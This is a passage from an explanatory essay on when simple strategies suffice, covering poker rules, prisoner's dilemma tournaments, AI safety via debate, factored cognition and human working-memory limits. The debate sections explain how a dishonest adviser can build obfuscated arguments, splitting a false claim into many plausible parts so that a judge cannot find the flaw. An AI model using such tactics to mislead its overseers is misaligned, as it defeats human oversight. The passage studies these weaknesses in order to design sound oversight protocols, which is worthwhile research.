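The argument also depends on simple models being able to imitate complicated ones. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) pictures the good models as a region large enough to hold several balls, each containing a simple model close to the complicated ones around it. If there is enough noise and the simple models approximate the others well enough, accuracy and simplicity no longer conflict. This conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, which comes close to assuming that good complicated strategies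 have simple ones near them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an exception for data with no noise whose labels come from a complicated function. The results of perfect play in chess endgames are data of this kind.

### Poker rules that people can remember

In poker, we can directly measure how much a player loses by using a simpler strategy. Computed poker strategies can fill terabytes, so Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, tried to extract rules that a person could use at the table. In the small game they studied, each player puts in 50 cents and receives one card from a deck numbered 1 to 10. The first player may bet up to $3 in steps of 10 cents, and the second player either calls or folds.

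Optimal play is messy even in this game. When every card is equally likely, a first player holding the worst card should bet $1.80 about 64 per cent of the time, 60 cents about 27 per cent and 10 cents about 9 per cent. A first player holding an 8 should always bet 30 cents. These numbers change if some cards are more likely than others.

Ganzfried and Yusuf solved 100,000 versions of the game, each with its own random probabilities for the cards. They then fitted decision trees to most of the solutions and tested them on the rest. From a tree four questions deep they read off two rules:

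- If your hand beats between 20 and 80 per cent of the hands the opponent might hold, check (bet nothing) or make an extremely small bet.
- If your hand beats 95 per cent of those hands, and at least 10 per cent of them are strong, bet everything.

In the game with equal chances, an 8 beats seven of the other nine cards, or 78 per cent of them. A player following the first rule would therefore check or bet almost nothing with an 8, but the exact answer is to bet 30 cents.

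They later measured how much more than perfect play trees five questions deep would lose to an opponent who knew the strategy and replied as well as possible. The loss was between 9 and 21 cents a hand, depending on how they presented the data to the tree. They considered this low because the largest possible loss was $3. But it is substantial compared with the starting pot of $1, since giving up the 50 cents every time would cost only a few times as much. These figures are for whole trees, which can have up to 32 endings, and the two memorable rules would probably do worse.

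A follow-up concerns the player who faces a bet. The usual rule of thumb is the minimum defence frequency, or MDF: if the pot is P and the bet is b, call at least P/(b + P) of the time, because otherwise the opponent can profit by bluffing with every weak hand. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, improved on it by adding the opponent's range advantage (RA), roughly the chance that the opponent holds the better hand:

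call with frequency min(MDF, MDF − 0.5 × RA + 0.25)

If the opponent bets the size of the pot and has a range advantage of 0.8, a player following the old rule calls half the time and one following the new rule calls 35 per cent of the time. Over 300,000 solved games, the old rule was typically 9.3 percentage points from the optimal calling frequency and the new rule 5.7. A quadratic formula with six coefficients, which hardly anybody could use during a hand, reduced the gap to 3.8. Adding one idea to the old rule therefore achieved most of the formula's improvement in calling frequency. Ganzfried and Chiswick did not measure the money lost, which depends on whether the opponent notices the error and changes how often they bluff.

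### Tit for Tat and its successors

For decades the best-known evidence for simple strategies came from the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of two tournaments in which computer programs played this game against one another. Tit for Tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The surviving Fortran code implements this rule in effectively one line. Axelrod credited the program's success partly to its simplicity.

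Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the 63 original programs and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate relative, which reassesses its opponent every 25 rounds, won 31 per cent. Their average scores per round were 2.878 and 2.861, so with different random numbers, another strategy could easily have won the original tournament and become famous. Knight and colleagues also found that the original field especially favoured Tit for Tat. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, had already argued that its success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the definition of winning.

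Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested it against a much larger field of 176 strategies, including several they had trained by machine. Most of the training imitated evolution. The program kept the best 10 of 40 candidates, replaced the rest with altered copies of those 10, and by default repeated this for 500 generations. The trained strategies were lookup tables, tables of probabilities, small neural networks, and machines that move between a few internal states according to what has just happened.

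They played the whole tournament 50,000 times, with 200 rounds in each match. Trained strategies took the top 11 places by median score, and Tit for Tat never won. The researchers also ran a noisy version, in which each move had a 5 per cent chance of flipping. These are some of the average scores per round, with a dash for strategies outside the top 15:

| Strategy | No noise | 5% noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
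| Trained lookup table with 64 rows | 2.955 | – |
| Trained 16-state machine | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| Trained table of four probabilities | 2.901 | – |
| DBS, a complex program written by people to cope with noise | 2.857 | 2.573 |
| Fool Me Once: defect forever after the opponent's second defection | 2.844 | – |
| Spiteful Tit for Tat: defect forever after two defections in a row | – | 2.383 |

Without noise, a simple strategy can score nearly as much as the best one. One such strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. It cooperates every time after mutual cooperation, about half the time if only the opponent defected, never if only it defected, and 12 per cent of the time after mutual defection. It scores 98 per cent as much as the winner, and Fool Me Once scores 96 per cent. These percentages somewhat overstate how good the simple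 rules are, because much of the field will cooperate with anybody who cooperates, and that alone earns 3 points a round. The trained strategies also had the advantage of having practised against many of the opponents they later met.

Harper and colleagues presented their results as evidence that complex strategies can be very effective, contrary to the folklore. But the winner is complex only compared with Tit for Tat. Its table gives one of two moves for each of the 64 combinations of six earlier moves, so the whole table can be recorded in 64 bits. Nobody has a comparably short explanation of why those particular moves work so well.

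An enormous search can sometimes end in a rule that people can learn. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search through strategies that depend on the last three rounds and can be written as tables of 64 rows. One of the strategies it found, CAPRI, can be described in plain language.

### Whether robustness demands simplicity

The noisy tournament is a fair test of the forum's argument that robust strategies tend to be simple, because a flipped move is the kind of accident that upsets a plan. DBS, which analyses how its opponent has been playing, won about 75 per cent of the repetitions, but it took six times as long to run as the trained machine that came third.

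Simple strategies finished further behind the winner when there was noise. Fool Me Once finished about 4 per cent behind without noise, while Spiteful Tit for Tat, which did best with noise of the rules above that fit in a sentence, finished 7 per cent behind. This doesn't necessarily contradict the statistical argument, because noise has a different effect in each case. Noise in medical records makes a pattern harder to find with limited data, whereas noise in the tournament creates new situations, such as a defection that may have been an accident, and a strategy that can respond to them separately will do better.

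Strategies trained with noise came second and third in the noisy tournament, and were also among the top 11 in the one without noise. Their robustness came from that training rather than from having few parts. But this kind of preparation has limits, as DBS did not win when only 1 per cent of moves were flipped.

Simple rules look better when nobody knows the conditions in advance. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran 45,686 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies, with varying lengths and amounts of noise, in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*. In tournaments with no noise and a fixed number of rounds, trained strategies again took most of the top places, while Tit for Tat typically finished about a third of the way down. When each match had a set chance of ending after every round, strategies that mostly defect took most of the top places. In the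 noisy tournaments where moves flipped less than half the time, the trained strategies dropped out of the top 15, while Spiteful Tit for Tat had the second-best typical rank and Grudger, which never forgives a defection, had the fourth.

That does support the forum's argument, but simplicity may not be why the two rules did well. When noise flips a large share of moves, every opponent soon seems to defect, and both rules then defect permanently. A program that always defects also made the top 15, which suggests that responding to an opponent's moves brought little benefit amid so much noise. Several other programs in the top 15 consult a whole team of strategies before each move, so large collections did well too. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) concluded in the published version of the analysis, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, that no strategy yet does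 well across diverse conditions.

### When the last few per cent decide

A strategy is near-optimal if its results are close to the best possible, even if it looks nothing like the best strategy. Someone who enters 999 digits of a thousand-digit lock code correctly has almost the right strategy but still can't open the lock. The theorem about short lists doesn't guarantee a good result for a strategy that merely resembles the best one, because its ε limits the loss in payoff.

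A small shortfall also matters when the game is repeated. Suppose two players are evenly matched under perfect play, but one adopts a simple strategy with a shortfall of 0.05, and the other plays perfectly and exploits it fully. The first player's chance of winning a single game falls from 50 to 45 per cent. The chance of winning the majority of games falls to about 16 per cent in a match of 101 games, and to less than one in a thousand in a match of 1,001.

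A prize for coming first has a similar effect, because only the order matters. A team from Southampton University submitted 60 of the 233 entries to an anniversary tournament in 2004. Its programs recognised one another and sacrificed their own scores to raise a chosen member's, which gave the team the top three places. Selection in a population, where successful strategies replace the others, also rewards relative advantage. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations of this with 164 strategies. Those with long memories and sophisticated behaviour outperformed many that do well in ordinary two-player matches. Some of the trained strategies evolved "handshakes", opening moves that let copies recognise each other and resist invaders.

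How well Tit for Tat does depends on how a competition picks its winner. Without noise, it can never finish a match more than 5 points behind its opponent, because it defects in the round after each defection by its opponent. A player earns 600 points over 200 rounds of mutual cooperation, so a 5-point deficit hardly affects a total score. But Tit for Tat never defects first, so it can never finish ahead of its opponent and could not win a match in a knockout competition decided on points.

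## What complexity theory says about checking a strategy one could not have found

Someone who can check that a strategy works can approve it without being able to find it themselves, and perhaps without knowing why it works. Complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve problems, has results on when a weak judge can check a strategy and what help the judge needs.

### When checking is easier than finding

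Suppose an adviser claims that 8,633 is not a prime number. You could look for a factor by trying one number after another, but if the adviser gives you 89 and 97, you only need to multiply them. The difference in effort can be enormous for larger numbers. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factorise a 600-digit product of two large primes, but it can multiply the primes in far less than a second.

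P is the class of problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, and NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check reasonably fast. "Reasonably fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

A winning strategy in a game rarely has such a compact proof, because of the branching replies that Fraenkel described. In a game that lasts ten moves, five for each player, with 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 30¹⁰ lines of play, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. A judge who checked one line a second would need about 19 million years. If the adviser writes out the winning player's moves, only the opponent's choices branch. That leaves 30⁵ lines, or 24.3 million, which would take nine months to check without a break. With one more move for each player, checking would take 23 years.

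*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a similar progression for people who supervise machines. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't do others, such as making an oddly shaped robot do a backflip, but they can recognise success. On still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the judge to notice, so somebody has to point them out. That criticism may itself be flawed, so the judge then needs a critic of the critic, and so on.

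### Splitting one judgement into many

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can split a hard judgement into many small ones, each of which somebody can make without knowing the whole problem. Paul Christiano and the research organisation Ought developed it as a way to supervise machines that are more capable than their supervisors. To decide whether a drug is safe, for example, one person might ask about its effects on the heart and the liver. Others would split those into questions about particular trials, until someone who had read only a single page could answer each one.

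This works only if people can judge every question at the bottom and can see at every level that the answers below support the answer above. The argument that a strategy works therefore has to be decomposable, though the strategy itself need not be. Perfect play in a chess endgame may follow no pattern anyone can describe, but the claim that a move wins still splits into one claim for each possible reply, and so on down to checkmates that a beginner can recognise. The moves that Gwern called brute facts therefore meet this condition, although the tree of claims is enormous. The quality of a novel is harder to check this way because the merit of one chapter depends on all the others.

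John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that people are bad at breaking problems into parts, and that anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen employees knows it. One reply was that groups achieve things individuals can't, often by dividing the work. Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well, as on assembly lines. But a general method of supervision requires people to divide nearly every problem, then divide the pieces, and a single piece they can't split without missing something crucial may spoil the result. He was more hopeful about mathematics.

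In late 2018, some people interested in the hypothesis tried programming in relay. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone, so both supporters and skeptics of the hypothesis could cite the result.

Another critic argued that companies are inefficient mainly because their employees have different interests, so a hierarchy of copies of one well-meaning person, Christiano's idealised version of the scheme, wouldn't have that problem. Wentworth answered that he had seen many coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. He also expected a large hierarchy to favour persuasive messages over correct ones, since an urgent-sounding mistake can travel all the way up if each reader finds it compelling.

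His objections are strongest against schemes in which people divide up the problem. If a machine proposes the division, the judge only has to check that the pieces fit together, though somebody still has to notice when a crucial piece is missing.

### Debate follows one path through the tree

An argument can be too large to read even when it is divided well into parts. Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum debate between two advisers, so that the judge hears only the part they disagree about. Both advisers see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who said the most that was true and useful.

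In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or the weather, because each adviser spends every turn on the point most likely to win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that debate is closely related to factored cognition, since both end at a claim small enough for a person to handle.

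In the ten-move game, the advisers can settle their disagreement by playing. Alice says that the first player can force a win, Bob denies it, and they play one game with Alice moving first. If she is right and plays perfectly, she wins however Bob replies. Otherwise, Bob can stop her by playing perfectly himself. The judge only has to check that the ten moves were legal and see who won, instead of examining 6 × 10¹⁴ lines. Irving and colleagues make the same point about Go, where a novice can't evaluate AlphaZero's moves but can count the score at the end.

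That one game is good evidence only if both advisers play well, because a single slip by the adviser who is right may lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Both advisers must also want to win, or they could agree on the result beforehand. The judge must know the rules and recognise a win. For debates in general, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only evidence can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

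Debate can also settle questions that don't look like games. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge asks her for separate counts below and above 500,000. The two counts have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

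Irving and colleagues proved that perfect debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. It includes perfect play in any game with a reasonable limit on the number of turns. Generalised chess probably falls outside it, because games on larger boards can last exponentially many moves.

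The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate, either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and the two values that went into it. If the calculation has about a million steps, the pointer takes 20 binary digits and the three values take one each, so the judge reads 23 digits. The paper proves that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

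The proofs assume that both advisers have unlimited computing power. If the results also held for real advisers, people could judge the strategies even if Putera is right about them. The judge would learn that a bewildering endgame move wins, but not why.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob could always say which half contained the lie because he knew the true counts. Now suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Fast computer tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both advisers know that Alice is wrong. She splits her claim in two: the number has no factor below some value X, and none between X and the number itself. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without information about the factors that nobody can work out, so he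 has to guess in every round.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in 2020. They thought judges could learn to distrust this particular trick, because the argument for the fast test looks so different from a search for factors. They were more worried by what happened when they tried debate with people.

In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, people argued about physics questions in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied, including one about a circular train track and one about a ball on a string.

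The honest arguments were long too. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. When the debaters got down to the smallest claims, their largest disagreement was over whether something was almost 100 per cent or 96 per cent certain. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

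A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the answer was "Not systematically". So the experiments show that these debaters were stuck, but a better physicist might have found the flaws.

The same post shows how to construct such arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. She can split each of these claims in a similar way, using new statements, and exactly one of the resulting claims will still be false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 small claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

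An honest argument with 1,024 true claims looks almost the same to the judge. In both cases, one adviser says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there is one somewhere, and nearly every claim the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the advisers to search for a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

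### Rules for advisers with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) deals with arguments small enough to search. It gives rules under which an adviser with the right answer can win with little more work than it took to solve the problem. The number of human judgements stays fixed however large the problem is, so a judge could assess a whole legal contract by reading a few of its sentences.

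Under these rules, Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. This defeats obfuscation, because if Alice has the resources to write every step, Bob has enough to check them all and point to the bad one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version for computations that involve chance. Alice states a probability at each step, and if Bob disputes one, the judge settles only that dispute.

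The ten-move game would be easy to handle this way, since a computer can write out 24.3 million lines, but chess would not. An argument in human terms can also be vastly longer than the machine's reasoning, just as Boolos's page-long proof becomes too long to write down in first-order logic.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to avoid writing everything out. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that part until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's estimates are.

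Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, knowing that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each part a probability of 0.9 of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, so his estimate for it is too low by only 0.1, and if she splits that part in the same way, the error shrinks to about 0.01. She gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, because Bob doesn't have to find it.

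Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If her claim needs all ten parts to be true, and they are, he can still express a little doubt about each one, and together these doubts are enough to defeat the argument. The two cases look the same under the protocol, so it rejects both. An honest adviser therefore needs an argument whose conclusion holds up under small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

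For example, suppose a drug counts as working if most studies are favourable, and two thirds are. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each can be enough to guarantee that one is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win if she can find a stable way to split the problem and can answer every question it leads to. They also proved that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low, even if her argument is obfuscated and unstable. But Bob needs more computing power than she does. The bound on his extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split, so with ten parts the factor is about a billion. The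 guarantee against dishonesty is an average over many questions, so it doesn't protect the judge on any particular one.

The original main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a new protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that this protocol works on every individual question, and that honesty is each adviser's best policy whatever the other does.

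In the new protocol, Alice says which parts of her argument are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each part. If Alice says that two thirds of the studies support the drug, but most studies actually don't, at least a quarter of those she counts as favourable must be misdescribed, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one. If she says that 50 of 99 studies support it, a single error could reverse the result, so he can object at once.

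Suppose an argument goes five levels deep, each claim rests on 99 studies or smaller claims, and ρ is 4 throughout. One run of the protocol has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a lie. About 4,700 runs are enough to raise that chance to 99 per cent. Without the protocol, the judge might have to examine 99⁵ claims, about 9.5 billion.

Li and colleagues also proved that nobody can do much better without knowing more about how the judge decides. If the argument is d levels deep and every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the judge and an honest Bob together must ask on the order of ρᵈ questions. The theorem assumes that they can question human judgement but can't inspect how it works.

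A forced win in the ten-move game is about as sensitive as an argument can be, because one good reply by the opponent refutes it. If the first player has only one winning move each time, every pair of moves has a sensitivity of 30. Over five pairs this multiplies to 30⁵, or 24.3 million, which is also the number of lines in the written-out strategy. So if Bob knows nothing about the game except how to ask who won a finished one, he saves the judge no work overall. A strong player can often see the refutation straight away, but only by using knowledge of the game that the theorem doesn't allow for.

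A conclusion's sensitivity to errors in the human answers behind it matters even with only one adviser. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able advisers, at least one of them truthful. They designed checks that don't need an opponent. If the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction ε of the human answers, one of their methods lets the judge check it with a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for every computation, because some conclusions depend on every answer.

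Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks less sensitive through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges, but it does much less for a chain of a thousand steps that must all be right, because a dishonest adviser only needs to misreport most of the answers about one false step to hide it.

### Missing facts and excessive size

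So far the judge has been able to answer the smallest questions, but sometimes a judge can't. If you asked someone in the tenth century how to cool a house, they might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through it. Even if you showed them the exact plans for an air conditioner, they wouldn't expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

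Yudkowsky calls this strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable for a judge if some of its strategies work through causes the judge can't yet model, so the judge wouldn't expect them to succeed even after hearing exactly what they are. Whether an agent can have such strategies depends on the subject. No adviser has one for noughts and crosses, and we understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction turns lead into gold. We understand human psychology less well, and people have often been surprised by how others manipulated them.

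Debate can't supply the missing facts by itself. Irving and colleagues observe that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. But an adviser could teach the person from the tenth century by having them feel air get warmer as a piston compresses it, let it cool, and then feel it get colder as it expands. After enough small demonstrations like this, the plans would start to make sense.

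A chess player who can't tell whether a move wins already knows the rules and can see the position, but there are too many lines to check. More facts about chess won't necessarily help. A new concept might help, as binary sums do in Nim, but one may not exist. The judge of an obfuscated argument has the same problem, and may understand every claim without knowing which one is false.

Expert intuition has some of both problems. Barnes and Christiano give the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another will be clean. That feeling may be reliable, but it comes from patterns across many cases rather than an argument the expert could lay out in a debate. The judge could learn the same patterns by working through the cases, but would become an expert in the process.

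## How human limits shape the plans people can follow

People usually divide a large problem into smaller ones. Someone making dinner picks a recipe, buys the food and then cooks it, without having to think about the oven while shopping. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that people do this because their minds are limited, and that intelligence in general doesn't require it. If he is right, the plans that people find natural may be a small and unusual sample of the plans that work.

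### Three limits

Griffiths starts from limits on time, computation and communication. A human life lasts less than a million hours. Each person has one brain with a fixed capacity, and nobody can copy the contents of their brain directly into somebody else's.

Griffiths attributes people's fast learning to their limited time. A person who had to see thousands of tigers before recognising one would not have lived long, so people rely on inductive biases, assumptions that let a learner reach the right conclusion from little data. Engineers can often give a machine more data instead. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Griffiths estimates that a person would have to talk nonstop for more than 5,000 years to produce that much text.

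People developed language, teaching and writing because their ability to communicate is limited, and these tools let each generation build on what earlier ones learned. A machine that can copy knowledge directly from another machine doesn't need a teacher.

On this account, people use subgoals because their computation is limited. A person who can't think a problem through to the end picks an intermediate state and plans only that far. Griffiths writes that a planner with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal without subgoals. His examples are the shortest solutions to the Rubik's cube, which are listed in an enormous table, and the Go programs whose play seemed alien to experts because the experts couldn't tell what goals the moves served.

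The Go example is less convincing than it looks. An expert who can't see a goal may have missed it. Like people, the programs save computation by not planning to the end of the game, but their method is different. They look some way ahead and then use a trained network to estimate who is winning.

Griffiths describes the general problem with an idea called rational metareasoning, which treats thinking as something that has a price. Each possible computation c gives the thinker an estimate of how well each action would turn out. The thinker should choose the computation that maximises

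(expected value of the best-looking action, as estimated by c) − cost(c)

A person who stops thinking before finding the best plan may therefore be acting sensibly, because a better plan might not repay the effort.

### What a subgoal saves

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, applied this to subgoals. Griffiths was one of the researchers. In their model, a planner moves around a map and wants to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The value of planning a route from place s to place z is

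R(s, z) = average of (−length of the route − time spent finding it)

The planner has a set of possible subgoals, Z, and can aim for one of them or go straight for the goal, g. The value of standing at s is then

V(s) = the largest value of R(s, z) + V(z), where z is g or any place in Z

with V(g) = 0. The best set of subgoals is the one that makes V highest on average over all the trips the planner might have to make.

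Suppose you want to walk from work to a post office six streets away. Every corner offers three ways to continue, so there are 3⁶, or 729, routes of that length. If considering a route takes as much effort as walking one street, checking them all and then walking has a value of −6 − 729, or −735. If you know a café that is halfway there, you only have to search two sets of 27 routes, and the value rises to −60. The café still helps if it is out of the way. If it is four streets from work and four from the post office, the two searches cover 162 routes and the value is −170.

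Now suppose the penalty for computation is a million times smaller. Going directly is worth about −6.0007 and the detour about −8.0002, so the detour is no longer worth taking. But a café that you know is on the shortest route is still a useful subgoal, because it saves a little computation without lengthening the trip. In this model, then, planners with more computing power first abandon the subgoals that make their plans worse, and they have no reason to abandon one that lies on the best route.

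Correa and colleagues tested the model on 806 people recruited online. Each learned a map of eight places, one of 30 maps drawn at random from 1,676 suitable ones. The screen showed the places in a random circle, so distances on the screen didn't reflect distances on the map. During a trip, participants saw only the connections from their current place. After 60 trips, half of them to a neighbouring place, participants answered questions such as which location they would set as a subgoal on the way from A to B.

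The table gives the improvement in predicting those answers over a model that picks places at random. Higher numbers are better.

| What the prediction is based on | Improvement |
| --- | --- |
| How often a place lies on shortest routes | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, if people search to a small depth and then deeper | 5,183 |
| Planning cost, if people search outwards in all directions | 4,413 |
| The shortest description of the best routes | 3,930 |
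| Clusters of closely connected places | 3,679 |
| How often the participant had been there | 3,223 |
| Planning cost, if people wander at random | 687 |

The top row is a rule of thumb that usually picks the same places as the full model in the second row, so people may use something like it as a shortcut. The rule is based on a property of the map, so any planner that needs to limit effort there has reason to choose similar subgoals. This gives some support to the idea that good solutions follow the problem's own divisions. But the search method matters too, since a planner that wanders at random gains nothing from a subgoal.

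The results rest mostly on what people said about their subgoals. When several routes were equally short, the one participants had taken was consistent with the subgoal they later named 75.4 per cent of the time, against 70.5 per cent expected by chance. The instructions also suggested setting subgoals, so we can't tell from the study how often people would do so unprompted. And the researchers didn't compare people who have more computing power with people who have less, the comparison Griffiths's argument is about.

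### How people look ahead

People can also save computation in ways other than dividing a problem. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that they ignore unpromising branches, stop looking ahead after a few steps, fall back on habit and picture a simplified version of the problem.

In one experiment, participants traced a path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen and earned more for larger disks. Each disk offered two ways to continue, so looking five steps ahead meant comparing 32 paths and looking ten ahead meant comparing 1,024. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* reports that people behaved as if they could do a fixed number of calculations per step. When they looked further ahead, they replanned less often.

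Researchers have recently studied harder games. In 4-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. A model that predicts people's moves well scores each position by the patterns on the board, explores the most promising lines of play first, drops poor ones and sometimes overlooks a pattern. When researchers fit this model to individual players, they find that experts look further ahead than novices and overlook patterns less often. In about 12.5 million online chess games, players spent more time on positions where thinking ahead would most improve their move, and stronger players did this more.

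People seem to ration their thinking fairly well, as Griffiths's account predicts, but there is still no step-by-step theory of how they plan in chess. Kuperwajs and colleagues also list as an open question how someone should search a tree of moves when their memory is limited, rather than when each calculation just carries a penalty.

### How much fits in the mind at once

In *The Magical Mystery Four*, psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in the central store of working memory. Estimates differ partly because psychologists count different things. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Juan Pascual-Leone argued that Cowan should also count the mental procedures people keep active, which would bring the total closer to seven. Cowan replied that the tasks behind the higher figure gave people enough time to rehearse or group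 the items.

To follow a plan, people must also remember how its parts relate, and memory may fail there first. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on word lists of different lengths. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but when they were wrong they usually gave another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one went.

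In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring mental capacity by how many things a person can relate in a single step. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

Graeme Halford and three other psychologists looked for the limit on how many variables adults can process at once in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They needed a task that people couldn't split into parts, so they used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, with a stronger preference for carrot cake than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate might itself be larger when the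 cakes have icing.

The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students who were used to reading such data. They had to complete written descriptions to match bar graphs. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took 8 bars and a four-way interaction took 16. To check that people weren't just struggling with a bigger graph, the researchers compared each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that together had the same number of bars and about as many words.

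In the University of Queensland study *How much information is too much information?* (2005), practised readers of graphs showing interactions between variables were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. One remark about the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Most people, who lack that practice, would probably do worse.

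Halford also warned that someone overloaded at work may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves out relevant factors, and make the wrong decision. A person judging a complicated strategy could make the same mistake and approve a simpler strategy than the one proposed.

### What chess masters see

Skilled chess players can remember far more than four pieces. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, then asked them to recreate the positions from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three placed only a few, and the master did no better than the others.

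Chase and Simon concluded that the master's working memory was ordinary but that each item in it was a chunk of several pieces, such as a castled king with its pawns. Random positions contain few familiar chunks. Their study tested only three players, and later studies found that masters keep a slight advantage even on random positions, perhaps because some familiar patterns appear by chance.

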